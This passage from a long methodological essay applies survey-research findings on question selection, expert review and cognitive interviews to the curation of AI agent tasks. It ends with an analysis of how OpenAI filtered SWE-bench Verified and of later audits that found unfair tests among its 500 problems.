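| Gigerenzer and colleagues, first experiment | By experimenters | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 |
| | At random | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
| Juslin and colleagues, review | By experimenters | 73% | 64% | 9 |
| | At random | 73% | 72% | 1 |

In the review, average confidence was the same for both kinds of question, and the whole difference was in how many answers were right. In terms of the selection formula, experimenters had a higher retention rate for questions that people tend to get wrong. The reviewers counted a study's questions as selected unless its report described random sampling, so a few of the "selected" sets may have been fairly representative, which would make the measured difference too small. The comparison is also between different studies on different topics, and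 about half of the random samples came from the reviewers' own laboratory.

The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky replied in 1992 that the random questions were easier. The students in the Konstanz experiment got 72% of them right, but only 53% of the chosen ones. Researchers had long known of a "hard–easy effect", in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When Griffin and Tversky asked people to compare American states, they got 68% of the questions about population right, 51% of those about voting rate and 49% of those about education level, and were overconfident.

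Juslin and colleagues answered that the hard–easy effect comes partly from two measurement problems. First, overconfidence is calculated as average confidence minus the share of correct answers. If a set happens to contain a few unlucky questions, the share of correct answers falls and measured overconfidence rises by the same amount, even if nobody's judgement has changed. Second, confidence scales end at 50% and 100%, so random errors in using the scale push ratings up at the bottom and down at the top. When they corrected their own laboratory's data for both problems, the effect shrank by about two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant. They warn, however, that combining corrections may compound errors.

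Their other answer was to compare sets of equal difficulty. Among hard sets with an average of 65% correct answers, overconfidence was 10 points for selected questions and 5 points for random ones. So selection seems to matter even at the same difficulty, but some overconfidence remains on hard random questions. A second experiment by Gigerenzer and colleagues, with 97 new students, also found some overconfidence on random questions. It was 1.8 points with one answer scale and 3.7 with another, the latter about three standard errors from zero. The gap from the selected questions, at 16.4 and 14.4 points, was still large.

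The dispute about difficulty matters less to curators than to psychologists. A psychologist who wants to know whether people are overconfident has to separate difficulty from selection, but for a curator, a harder set is one effect of selection. Gigerenzer and colleagues showed this by taking 50 of the random city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge questions. The same students looked just as overconfident on this subset as on the general-knowledge questions. Developers' pass-rate filters also select training tasks by difficulty, so an agent's success rate on the remaining tasks may be a poor guide to its success rate on the whole pool.

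The students seemed to know that quiz questions are unrepresentative. After every 50 questions, they estimated how many they had got right. They were off by about one on average on the general-knowledge questions, but underestimated their score by about nine on the random city questions, apparently because they expected the usual trick questions. Someone who has spent years with benchmark tasks might likewise have a good sense of those tasks but a poor sense of ordinary requests, though these experiments didn't test that.

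Random sampling also leaves much to judgement. Griffin and Tversky's questions were about American states, but someone still chose to ask about education levels, on which people did no better than chance. A developer who samples spreadsheet requests at random has already decided that spreadsheets matter. Researchers can't always foresee the effect of choosing one domain over another. Hoffrage, in *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic*, expected two randomly sampled sets of questions to differ in difficulty, but German participants did practically as well on American cities, many of which they had never heard of, as on German ones.

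### Predicting which test items disadvantage a group

Unlike the quiz-setters, test publishers try to be fair to particular groups of people, and they have a statistical check on their reviewers. An item shows differential item functioning if people from two groups who are equally good at what the test measures have different chances of answering it correctly. A maths question about cricket might show this if children who had never seen the game did worse on it than other children with the same maths ability.

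The usual way to find such items is to match people on their total score. At each score level $k$, let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the numbers of people in one group who get the item right and wrong, let $C_k$ and $D_k$ be the same numbers for the other group, and let $N_k$ be the total. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the levels into a single odds ratio:

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k}.$$

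A value of 1 means matched members of the two groups have the same odds of answering the item correctly, and a value of 2 means the first group's odds are twice as high.

This check is still needed after expert review. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* explains that ACT, the American testing organisation, reviews every item for bias and sensitivity before trying it out on students, but that statistics from the trial still flag some items. A panel of content experts, diverse in gender and ethnicity, then looks for the cause. So reviewers who were specifically looking for bias let through some items that functioned differently for different groups. This doesn't show how good the reviewers are, since they may have removed many worse items, and a flagged item may turn out to be harmless.

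Statistics can show that an item behaves differently between groups without explaining why. Gierl, Rogers and Klinger (1999), in *Using Statistical and Judgmental Reviews*, studied a Canadian provincial test of mathematics and social studies that sixth-graders took in English or French. They used three statistical methods, including Mantel–Haenszel, to flag items on which the language groups differed, then used judgement to interpret the flagged items. Reviewers are probably more useful in this role, because they don't have to guess which of several hundred items will behave differently.

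A developer could use the same calculation to check a curator. Clerks' tasks may have a lower retention rate because more of them have missing files, so a fair comparison has to match tasks on quality. Suppose a curator makes these decisions:

| Tasks | Programmers' tasks kept | Clerks' tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| Files complete | 180 of 200 | 35 of 50 |
| Files missing | 10 of 50 | 15 of 150 |
| All | 190 of 250 | 50 of 200 |

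If we ignore whether files are missing, the odds of keeping a programmer's task are 9.5 times the odds of keeping a clerk's. The Mantel–Haenszel ratio, which adjusts for missing files, is (10.8 + 6.75)/(2.8 + 3.0), or about 3. Missing files therefore account for much of the gap, but the curator still keeps programmers' tasks more often than matched clerks' tasks.

Testers know well that the check can miss bias when every item disadvantages a group by about the same amount, because they match people on the total score and no single item stands out. A developer who matched tasks on engineers' ratings of "quality" would have the same problem, because a bias against clerical work would lower the ratings themselves, so the comparison would not reveal it. Matching on whether a file is missing is safer, since it depends little on taste.

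### Sampling situations as well as people

The idea of drawing quiz questions at random from a natural domain goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. He proposed representative design, in which researchers sample situations from people's surroundings just as they sample people from a population. In a standard experiment, researchers instead vary one or two features of a situation and control the rest. This is a good way to isolate a cause, but it may create a situation that hardly anyone meets outside a laboratory.

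Brunswik's 1944 study of how people perceive size, which Hoffrage and Hertwig describe, followed one graduate student at Berkeley. An experimenter interrupted her at intervals during her daily activities, on the street, on campus, in the laboratory and at home, and asked which length in view was most conspicuous to her at that moment. The experimenter therefore didn't choose the objects, whereas in a laboratory study of the same question the experimenter might choose a few shapes and place them at fixed distances.

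A developer could do something similar by interrupting office workers at random times and recording what they were working on. This would pick up dull or awkward jobs that neither a curator nor the workers would think to propose. It would also record context that a list of requests leaves out, such as the half-finished workbook a worker has open and the email they are answering.

This would be harder for a developer than it was for Brunswik, who needed only a judgement of size at each interruption. A developer needs files that people are willing to share and a result that a grader can score. If only tidy moments meet those requirements, the requirements have reintroduced selection at a later stage. People also don't necessarily want an agent to do what they spend their day doing. Someone who spends an hour on the phone to a supplier, for example, may not want to hand the call over.

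Sampling situations doesn't make the participants representative. Brunswik sampled many situations but had only one participant. Gigerenzer and colleagues sampled cities at random, but the participants in their first experiment were all students at one university, and 85% had grown up in the same German state. A developer that recorded thousands of random moments from its own staff would have the same problem as Xiaomi with its employees' requests.

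### When deliberate choice makes sense

Random sampling is inaccurate when the sample is small. Suppose half of the target population's work is clerical, and a developer has room for only 20 tasks. The clerical share of a random sample will typically be off by $\sqrt{0.25/20}$, or about 11 percentage points. A curator whose sets are always off by 5 points would do better. At 100 tasks the two are about equally accurate, and at 10,000 the random sample is typically off by only half a point. Judgement is therefore easier to defend for a small test set than for a training set with thousands of tasks.

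Nobody knows in advance whether the curator is off by 5 points or 25. Neyman accepted that purposive selection sometimes gives perfect results, but he attributed them to "the uncontrollable intuition of the investigator and good luck".

Rare but important tasks are another reason to choose deliberately. If one invoice in a thousand is fraudulent, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no fraud ($0.999^{500} = 0.61$). A developer who wants an agent to notice fraud therefore has to search for fraudulent invoices. The resulting set will contain a far higher proportion of fraud than real work does, which is fine if nobody treats the agent's average score on it as an estimate of everyday performance.

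Deliberate choice is also better for learning where an agent fails, or how its success depends on some feature of the task. Gigerenzer and colleagues call it "quite reasonable" to choose hard and misleading questions to test people's limits. Neyman allowed an exception for studies of how one quantity changes with another, where extreme cases give more precision. For example, a developer might want to know how much success improves as instructions get more detailed. If the relationship is roughly a straight line, putting half of the tasks at each end of the range gives the same precision as spreading three times as many tasks evenly along it. But with no tasks in the middle, the developer would not notice if the relationship bends there.

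Random sampling needs a sampling frame, a list to draw from, and sometimes none exists. For example, nobody has a list of everything that clerks would ask of an agent, especially clerks who have never used one. A curator then has to decide which workplaces to visit and whom to ask. This purposive selection may well reach more of the target population than a random sample of existing users would.

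In most of these cases, a developer can choose the kinds of task by judgement and then draw the individual tasks at random. For example, someone who knows that disputed invoices exist can reserve places for them and fill those places by random draw. Neyman also showed that, to get the most precise overall average from a fixed number of draws, the number from stratum $i$ should be proportional to $M_i S_i$, where $M_i$ is the size of the stratum and $S_i$ is the standard deviation within it. If a pool has 900 routine invoices and 100 disputed ones, and results on the disputed invoices have nine times the standard deviation, the two products are equal (900 × 1 and 100 × 9), so half of the sample should be disputed invoices. The developer can then weight the two kinds back to their real proportions.

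This rule depends on knowing how much each kind of task varies, and a bad guess about that can give a worse result than sampling each kind in proportion to its size. Neyman recommended proportional sampling when nobody knows what later researchers will study. Gini and Galvani were in that situation, and a developer training a general office agent probably is too.

Gini and Galvani's idea of matching known averages also survives, combined with random sampling. *Sample survey theory and methods* describes a version that Deville and Tillé published in 2004, which draws units at random while keeping the sample in line with known population totals. Survey statisticians in Europe, especially France, now use it to choose businesses for surveys. A developer who knew the real shares of industries and file formats could match a training set to those shares in the same way, while still choosing the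 individual tasks at random.

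## Expert review compared with cognitive interviews

Even a random sample of questions or tasks will contain some badly written ones, so someone still has to check each item. Survey researchers mostly do this in two ways. In an expert review, specialists read an item and predict its problems without watching anyone use it. In a cognitive interview, a person from the target population answers the item and reveals how they understood it. Developers who filter agent tasks by reading them are doing something close to expert review. Researchers who applied both methods to the same survey questions found that the two methods often flagged different items.

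### How a cognitive interview works

*Improving Survey Methods with Cognitive Interviews in Small- and Medium-scale Evaluations* (Ryan, Gannon-Slater and Culbertson, 2012) describes four stages of answering a question. People have to understand the question (comprehension), recall relevant facts or experiences (retrieval), combine these into an opinion or estimate (judgement), and fit the result to the available answers (response). The stages can overlap or repeat, and an answer can go wrong at any of them.

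In *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, Blair and Conrad (2011) imagine a seemingly clear survey question, "Do you own a car?", whose author meant to include small trucks and SUVs. Someone who owns only a truck and doesn't think of it as a car will answer "no" without hesitation. The answer is plausible, so neither the truck owner nor the question's author notices the error. People who also own an ordinary car answer correctly even if they misunderstand the question, so all the errors come from people who own only trucks or SUVs.

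For cognitive interviews, researchers first recruit participants, usually whoever is available, with some attention to variety in age or education. If the survey is for a particular group, they may look for members of that group. For one health questionnaire, researchers interviewed children with and without asthma.

The interviewer uses practice questions to teach each participant to think aloud. The participant then works through the draft and says whatever comes to mind while answering. The interviewer mostly keeps quiet, notes hesitations and sighs, and gives a reminder after a long silence. Many interviewers also use probes, which are follow-up questions such as "What do you think of when you hear …?" For the car question, a useful probe would be "Which vehicles were you counting?" Interviewers may script their probes or improvise them. Probing brings out things people wouldn't mention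 unprompted, but it can change how they approach the next question.

Afterwards, researchers code the problems, labelling each one by type or by the stage of answering at which it arose. Some compare notes instead, because a label like "comprehension" doesn't show how to fix the question. Researchers then reword the troublesome questions and try the new versions on other people.

Ryan and colleagues used this procedure on a survey about No Child Left Behind, a US law that penalised schools for poor test results. They asked teachers whether its testing had changed their instruction for the better or the worse. One teacher thought maths and literacy had gained while science and social studies had lost out, and said she would "probably mark a 4 and a 2". She understood the question and had plenty to say, but could not form a single judgement. The researchers split the question into one about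 positive effects and one about negative effects. When they tried the new version on 860 people, teachers reported both kinds of effect.

In a survey of students' health, the order of the questions led one participant to interpret one of them too narrowly. The survey asked "How often are you aware of the nutritional content of the food you eat?" just after a question about eating out. She answered only about restaurants, and explained that she was following on from the previous question. The researchers moved the restaurant question to the end of that part of the survey, and a participant in the next round thought about food more widely. This is weak evidence that the move solved the problem, since only one person tried most of the questions in each round. But an expert who judged each question separately would have been unlikely to notice the problem.

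### Experts who disagree

Expert review is quicker and cheaper than cognitive interviews, but its results depend heavily on the expert. In *Examining expert reviews as a pretest method*, DeMaio and Landreth (2004) gave a 48-question telephone survey on recycling to three survey methodologists from different US government agencies, each with at least ten years' experience. Working alone, they listed every problem they saw, then named the five worst questions and the five most important problems.

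| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems listed | 158 | 27 | 65 |
| Questions with at least one problem | 46 | 19 | 40 |
| Questions affected by the five main problems | 38 | 14 | 10 |

Two or more experts agreed on only 21% of the 204 distinct problems. Some disagreement was inevitable because Expert A listed so many more problems than the others. But if A had also listed every problem that B and C listed, and B and C had none in common, agreement would have been 58% (92 of 158). The experts agreed no more often on which questions were worst. All three named one question, two named another, and ten questions appeared on only one list.

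The experts may have disagreed partly because they recorded problems differently. An expert who objects to the vague word "recycling" might record it once, or at every question that uses it. Differences in how long each expert spent could also explain much of the disagreement, but DeMaio and Landreth didn't record this. The experts reported similar types of problem, and comprehension was the largest category for all three. Still, a survey designer who hired only Expert B would have left 29 questions alone, while one who hired only Expert A would have reconsidered nearly all of them. DeMaio and Landreth advise against relying on a single expert, and suggest panels and a structured checklist.

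*Questionnaire Pretesting Methods* (Rothgeb, Willis and Forsyth, 2005) found that checklists can create a different problem. The study compared three methods at the US Census Bureau, Westat and the Research Triangle Institute, with three researchers from each. Every researcher reviewed one questionnaire informally, applied a checklist to another, and conducted three cognitive interviews on a third. Rotating the questionnaires meant that each organisation used every method on all 83 questions. In earlier comparisons, different people had used different methods, so nobody could tell whether the method or the people caused a difference.

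Researchers using the checklist flagged a question 98% of the time. The checklist had 26 checks, and failing any one counted as a problem. If each check independently had a 10% chance of wrongly failing a sound question, only about 6% of sound questions would pass all 26. Rothgeb and colleagues suspect that the checklist produced many false alarms. A checklist can help an author find things to improve, but a curator who rejected every item that failed a check would keep almost none.

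Informal review and cognitive interviews each led to a flag about half the time, but often for different questions. The correlation between the two methods' scores was 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Correlations between organisations were slightly higher, at 0.34 to 0.38 across all methods combined. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because each organisation tried each question on only three people and scores ranged only from 0 to 3.

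The researchers also classified the problems in the 15 questions with the most flags. Half of the problems from cognitive interviews concerned a question's content, such as a vague term, compared with 29% of those from expert review. Difficulty remembering or knowing the answer made up 19% of the interview problems and 8% of the experts'. Experts more often objected to a question's structure (22% against 4%), and only they noticed that some questions would be hard for an interviewer to read out. These percentages come from 65 expert comments and 75 interview comments, and the differences were not statistically significant when the researchers grouped the problems into broader categories. The differences do make sense, though, because an expert can spot a clumsy sentence but may not know how other people understand a familiar word.

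### Checking both methods against survey answers

Two methods can agree and both be wrong, so Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau (2012), in *Evaluating Survey Questions*, compared expert reviews and cognitive interviews with three statistical measures of people's answers. They used five sets of three questions, and the questions in each set asked about the same thing in different words. The topics were neighbours, reading, diet, visits to the doctor and skimmed milk.

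Four experts rated every question from 1 (very good) to 5 (very bad). Five experienced interviewers tried each question on about 15 people, while an observer watched through a one-way mirror. Yan and colleagues counted a problem only if both the interviewer and the observer recorded one. They also put six of the questions to 3,000 people online, 2,020 of whom answered again about five weeks later. They put the other nine questions to a separate group of 2,410 people.

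They estimated reliability, for the six repeated questions only, from the correlation between a person's answers on the two occasions. To estimate validity, they correlated each question with another that ought to be related to it, such as the number of books someone reads with his or her level of education. If $y$ is the question and $x$ the related one,

$$\text{corr}(y,x) = r_y\,v_y\,\rho,$$

where $r_y$ is the question's reliability, $v_y$ its validity, and $\rho$ the true correlation between the two things. Three questions about reading all share the same $\rho$, so the one with the strongest correlation should be the most accurate.

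The remaining measure came from latent class analysis, a statistical model that assumes everyone belongs to one of two hidden groups, such as frequent and infrequent readers. The model uses the pattern of answers to all three questions to estimate how often each question puts people in the wrong group. It requires no outside record of the truth, but it assumes that errors on the three questions are unrelated within each group, which is a strong assumption when the questions are similar.

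The questions about diet produced the clearest conflict.

| Question about diet | Experts' average rating (5 is worst) | Interviews with a problem | Misclassification rate | Strength of correlation with support for a healthy diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you, from 0 to 9? | 4.00 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Do you care strongly, somewhat, a little or not at all? | 4.50 | 0% | 0.47 | 0.40 |
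| Do you worry about what you eat, or not? | 4.25 | 13% | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The experts and the latent class model ranked the questions in one order, while the interviews and the validity estimates ranked them in the reverse order. The experts' ratings differed so little that Yan and colleagues treated them as ties. But even as ties, the ratings gave no reason to prefer the version that caused participants no trouble.

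The same split appeared across all 15 questions. Experts' ratings correlated at 0.53 with the misclassification rates, so questions that experts rated worse tended to have higher estimated error rates. The share of interviews with a problem correlated at −0.56 with validity, so questions that troubled participants tended to be less valid. However, the experts' ratings and the interview results tended to disagree with each other (−0.41, not statistically significant). With so few questions, these figures are very uncertain. Even if the 15 questions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between interview problems and validity would run from about −0.07 to −0.83.

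The validity estimates are probably a better standard than the error rates from latent class analysis. In an earlier study, the same researchers compared alumni's survey answers with university records. Latent class analysis correctly identified the worst question, but its estimated error rates were often far from the true ones. The 2012 results therefore favour interviews somewhat, although neither method did well on the type of problem that both find most often. Experts and interviewers largely agreed on which questions would be hard to answer from memory (0.86), but not on which would be hard to understand (−0.09).

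Yan and colleagues had also deliberately made two questions worse. One was a vague question about whether local people help "other people" rather than their neighbours, and only the interviews singled it out. The other was a long-winded question about books, which no method singled out and which the experts rated best in its set. It's unclear whether this counts as one success for interviews and none for the other methods, because the survey answers don't clearly show that either question was worse than its alternatives. The researchers may have misjudged how much worse they had made the questions.

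In *Discussion*, one of the responses the journal published alongside the study, Madans and Beatty argue that counting problems misses the main benefit of cognitive interviews, which is learning what a question means to the people answering it. They think no wording is ideal, because a definition that helps one person may confuse another who had no trouble before. They also warn that a study's findings apply only to the interviews it included, since interviewers differ in skill and standardised interviews lose some of the method's flexibility. Finally, they object to the validity measure, because answers to a question can correlate with something else without measuring what its author intended. For example, answers to a question about books might correlate with education partly because educated people exaggerate how much they read.

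In their rejoinder, Yan and colleagues say that many designers do sort questions into those that are ready and those that need work. They ask what a method is for if the problems it finds have nothing to do with valid or reliable answers. They accept that future studies should examine when each method is useful, but say researchers can't keep taking the methods' value "on faith".

Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on whether the item can be rewritten. An author who can rewrite a question needs to know how people misread it, while a curator who can only keep or reject an item needs a reliable verdict. The verdicts in this study were unreliable. Among the three interviewers who did at least seven interviews each, correlations between their results across the 15 questions ranged from 0.14 to 0.33, and the median correlation between experts was 0.36.

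Panels may be more consistent than individual experts. Yan and colleagues summarise a 1994 study by Stanley Presser and Johnny Blair, in which expert panels gave more consistent results across trials than cognitive interviews did and were the most cost-effective of four methods. This consistency is less reassuring if everyone on the panel misses the same problems.

### Predicting problems in real surveys

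Later evidence is more favourable to expert review. Maitland (2015), in *A Comparison Of Ex-ante, Laboratory, and Field Methods for Evaluating Survey Questions*, used questions from earlier studies that had checked people's answers against records. Expert review alone explained 36% of the variation in accuracy between questions, cognitive interviews alone explained 7%, and the two together explained 41%.

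This appears to contradict Yan and colleagues, who found that interview results tracked validity and expert ratings did not. The difference may come from the questions. Records can confirm only answers to factual questions, while nine of Yan and colleagues' 15 questions were about attitudes. Experts may be better at spotting what makes a factual question hard to answer. The two studies also measured validity differently, and neither shows that one method is better for every kind of question.

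Maitland also looked at 88 questions from a survey with recorded interviews. Cognitive interviews best predicted which questions people would leave unanswered, ahead of a checklist, expert review and two computer tools. The checklist best predicted how long people took to answer. The survey team had asked the same people 53 of the questions again two weeks later, so Maitland could measure reliability. The best predictions drew on all five methods, including recall problems found by the interviews and the checklist, and experts' warnings about sensitive topics. Maitland concludes that good predictions usually need several methods, and that researchers don't always have to watch people answer to detect a problem.

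One of the computer tools, the Survey Quality Predictor, estimates a question's quality from features such as its wording and answer scale. Yan and colleagues also tried it and found that it tended to give higher scores to questions that the experts disliked. Felderer, Repke and colleagues (2026) have since updated its algorithm in *Predicting the Validity and Reliability of Survey Questions*, so these results may not apply to the current version.

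A cognitive interview can also go well and still reveal little about how people answer the real survey. In 2020, stakeholders told the US agricultural statistics agency that it might be counting some stored grain twice, once on farms and once in commercial stores, and the agency tested its surveys in response. *Conducting Small-Scale Multimethod Questionnaire Evaluation* (Ridolfo and Thompson, 2023) describes 16 cognitive interviews with farms, which revealed no major problems understanding the questions. Participants correctly left out grain they stored elsewhere, and some said the words "on this operation" were essential to the question.

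The researchers then listened to recordings of 60 telephone interviews from the real survey. The agency's interviewers made major changes to the wording about half the time, and skipped the question in 21% of cases in one survey round and 25% in the next. They never mentioned key details, such as the date or the restriction to grain on the farm, in 20% of interviews in the first round and 33% in the second. Cognitive interviews could not have revealed this, because participants had a paper questionnaire in front of them. Ridolfo and Thompson don't know whether the changes led to wrong answers, and the farmers on the recordings rarely sounded confused.

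### How many interviews are enough?

The University of Michigan's *Cognitive Interviews Best Practices* (2007) cites 5 to 15 interviews per round as typical. Blair and Conrad show why this may be too few. Let $p$ be the share of interviews in which a problem occurs, and $d$ the chance that the researchers notice it when it does. The chance of noticing it at least once in $n$ interviews is

$$P = 1 - (1 - dp)^n.$$

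If a problem affects 5% of people and researchers always notice it when it occurs, they need 14 interviews for an even chance of finding it and 58 for a 95% chance. If they notice it only 40% of the time, they need 148 interviews for a 95% chance.

Blair and Conrad also tested this. They took 60 questions from established surveys and damaged the wording of each one. Ten interviewers, most of them new to the method, then interviewed nine people each. The 90 interviews revealed 210 different problems. Blair and Conrad then repeatedly drew smaller random sets from the 90 to estimate what a smaller study would have found. Five interviews revealed 47 problems on average, or 22% of the total. It took 20 interviews to find half the problems and about 50 to find 80%.

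Small samples were better at finding serious problems than minor ones, judging by three experts' estimates of how often each problem would occur and how much it would distort answers. But with 25 interviews, about a fifth of the most serious problems had less than a 50% chance of being found. The experts' estimates agreed only weakly (0.23), so the ratings of seriousness are imprecise. The total of 210 problems may also include false alarms, in which case the count would have kept rising with each new interview even after the researchers had found every real problem.

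The formula also shows how much recruitment matters. Suppose a question about "your usual working hours" confuses half of shift workers and nobody else, that shift workers are 10% of participants, and that researchers notice the confusion 60% of the time. Across all participants $p$ is 0.05, and ten interviews have a 26% chance of revealing the problem. If all ten participants are shift workers, $p$ is 0.5 and the chance is 97%. Reaching 97% with a general sample would take about 117 interviews. But researchers need to suspect that shift workers might read the question differently before they decide to recruit ten of them. Blair and Conrad suggest interviewing in rounds, so that researchers can recruit more people from any group that had more trouble in an earlier round.

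Even a sample with the right mix of people may not reveal everyone's problems equally well. Blair and Conrad cite earlier research in which more educated participants gave more useful accounts of their thinking. So $d$ is probably lower for less educated people, and researchers would need more interviews with them to find equally common problems.

### False alarms and repairs

More interviews don't help if the problems they find aren't real. Conrad and Blair (2003), in *Aspects of data quality in cognitive interviews*, call for research into the quality of what people report when they think aloud, and Yan and colleagues cite their work as evidence that interviews may produce many false alarms. This could happen because interviewers are looking for difficulties, and people may look for one too when asked "How easy or difficult was it for you to come up with your answer?" In a real survey,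 the same person might have answered correctly in a few seconds.

A false alarm does harm if it leads a designer to change a question that worked. There is also little evidence that revisions help when the problem is real. In a follow-up to the comparison of three organisations, the same researchers put the 15 worst questions and revised versions of them into a telephone survey, with a random split between the two. According to Yan and colleagues' summary, questions that had looked bad in testing also caused many problems in the survey, which supports the testing. But the revisions did not significantly reduce missing answers or the problems that researchers heard in the interviews. The survey's interviewers thought respondents had less trouble with the new versions, but that they themselves had more.

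In another study by DeMaio and Landreth, three teams used different forms of cognitive interview on the same questionnaire. The teams generally noticed the questions that at least two experts had criticised for the same reason. But when researchers tested the three revised questionnaires in interviews, only one had fewer problems than the original.

Repairs probably work best when designers can check them against survey answers. In their first interviews, Ryan and colleagues found little reason to worry about nine questions on changes in school policy, since only two of eight teachers had trouble, and only with two of the questions. They left out a "don't know" option so that teachers wouldn't use it to avoid thinking. In the trial survey, more than half of people answered "no change" to most of these questions, and over 10% skipped them. The researchers then held new interviews and found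 that many teachers had no idea what was happening elsewhere in the school, so "no change" seemed the closest answer. After the researchers added "don't know", between 5% and 30% of people chose it, depending on the question, and "no change" became less common on most of them.

### Questions that nobody wrote

Every study here looked for faults in a finished list of questions. Neither experts nor participants were asked to identify missing questions. Suppose a survey of how people travel asks about cars but not buses. Interviews with truck owners could fix the wording of "Do you own a car?", but someone who takes the bus to work will correctly answer "no" without any trouble at comprehension, retrieval, judgement or response, so the interviewer will record that the question worked.

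A participant might remark that the survey ignores buses, but only if the researchers recruited someone who takes the bus, and the remark helps only if they don't dismiss it as a digression. Interviews about an agent's spreadsheet task have the same limitation. If the clerk who tries the task spends most of the day on the phone, the researchers will learn that the task leaves out most of the job only if the clerk mentions it and they take the comment seriously.

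## The SWE-bench Verified filter and ordinary coding requests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies have widely used to test coding agents. OpenAI made it by screening an older set, SWE-bench, and published the reviewers' labels and the rule for combining them (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Because it is a test set, it shows how a filter behaves but not how training on the surviving tasks affects an agent.

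### How OpenAI screened the problems

Each SWE-bench problem comes from an issue, meaning a bug report or request, in one of 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests then grade the agent's change. Some come from the human developer's fix and check that the problem is gone, while others check that existing features still work.

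A test can reject good fixes if it was written to confirm a different one. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user of the scikit-learn library reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting, and asks "Is there anything I am missing?" The hidden test requires a deprecation warning in the exact words that the project's developers settled on in a later discussion, which the agent can't see.

OpenAI recruited 93 developers experienced in Python to review 1,699 randomly chosen problems. Each problem received separate ratings from three of them, on a scale of 0 to 3, for whether the issue was underspecified and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a problem if any of these ratings was 2 or 3, or if it had another major fault. The developers judged by reading alone, as in an expert review of survey questions. They had time to get to know each project but weren't necessarily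 experts in it, so they may have found some issues vaguer than a regular contributor would.

The developers flagged 38.3% of the problems for underspecified issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the rule removed 68.3% in total. About 540 problems remained, and OpenAI chose 500 of them.

The two kinds of flag overlapped heavily. At most 7.2% of the problems (68.3 − 61.1) had acceptable tests and were removed for another reason, so at least 81% of the underspecified issues also had tests that a reviewer thought unfair. This makes sense, because whether a test is fair depends on what the issue says. For example, a test that requires a particular error message is unfair unless the issue quotes that message. A curator who wants to keep vague requests will therefore usually have to change the tests as well.

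OpenAI had good reason to be strict, because it was using SWE-bench to track how well its models could do software work on their own, as part of its framework for catching dangerous capabilities early. An impossible problem makes a model look less capable than it is, whereas discarding a sound problem does little harm if plenty remain. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings because reviewers easily miss faults, and it conceded that the filter was "likely to be overzealous". The veto suited this purpose, even though it compounds any bias that reviewers share.

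### A shift toward short tasks

The reviewers also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer. They put 77.8% of the original problems at under an hour, compared with more than 90% of the final 500. That share rose even though OpenAI included as many of the surviving long tasks, those taking an hour or more, as it could. About 377 of the 1,699 original problems were long, and the final set has 45 of them. If those were all the long tasks that survived, the filter kept about 12% of long tasks and 37% of short ones.

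This could have happened even if reviewers had no preference for easy problems. A longer change involves more details that the issue might leave out, and more tests that might require them. Many of the long tasks may have been impossible to grade fairly, but an agent's score on the remaining problems is still a weaker measure of how well it handles long tasks than a score on the original mix would have been.

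GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time, solved 16% of SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified with the best agent software tested on each. Average scores across several agents also rose within difficulty categories, and OpenAI takes this as evidence that the filter removed impossible problems rather than hard ones. Removing impossible problems probably explains much of the increase, but scores would also rise if the filter removed solvable requests that were hard to interpret. This comparison can't separate the two effects.

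*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) calls the filtered benchmark a "somewhat biased subset" of real coding, with clearly written issues and well-defined solutions. It also reports that 87% of the problems are bug fixes and that nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. OpenAI's reviewers weren't responsible for all of this, because SWE-bench had already required the original fix to include changes to the project's tests, which favours small, isolated bugs.

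Rules for collecting tasks can make a large difference before anyone judges the tasks. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, compared 2,487 tasks from five collections. Three of the collections are meant to test adding features. One of these three selects changes that add new functions or classes and gives the agent their names, while another excludes any change that adds or deletes a function.

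### Flaws that survived the filter

By early 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

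Tests that required particular implementation details accounted for 35.5 percentage points of this. For example, one issue is a request for a tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the issue doesn't name, so a working solution with a different function name fails. Another 18.8 points came from tests of features that the issue didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1 points from miscellaneous faults.

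The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a capable model struggled with them. Unfair tests are a common reason for a model to struggle, so flawed problems were especially likely to enter the audit. If the engineers were right, 82 problems had material flaws, or 16% of the full set of 500. This is a minimum, because nobody audited the other 362. Some of those may have the opposite fault, tests too weak to reject a wrong solution, which a model's high success rate would hide.

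Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimate how many problems in the whole set have faulty tests, but they count only tests that are too strict. They asked two language models whether each problem's tests would accept every correct fix that competent developers might write after reading the issue but not the tests. Both models flagged 23% of the 500 problems. The rate was 85% among problems that none of the 30 best agents solved and 5% among those that at least 90% of them solved, so an audit of failures alone would find a much higher rate than an audit of the whole set. On separate problems with known answers, the two models together caught 89% of the bad tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. Those problems were fairly clear-cut, so the models may do worse on borderline cases.

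In 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5–10% of the problems were invalid, which now looks too low. OpenAI's filter probably discarded many usable problems, and it still let through dozens with unfair tests.

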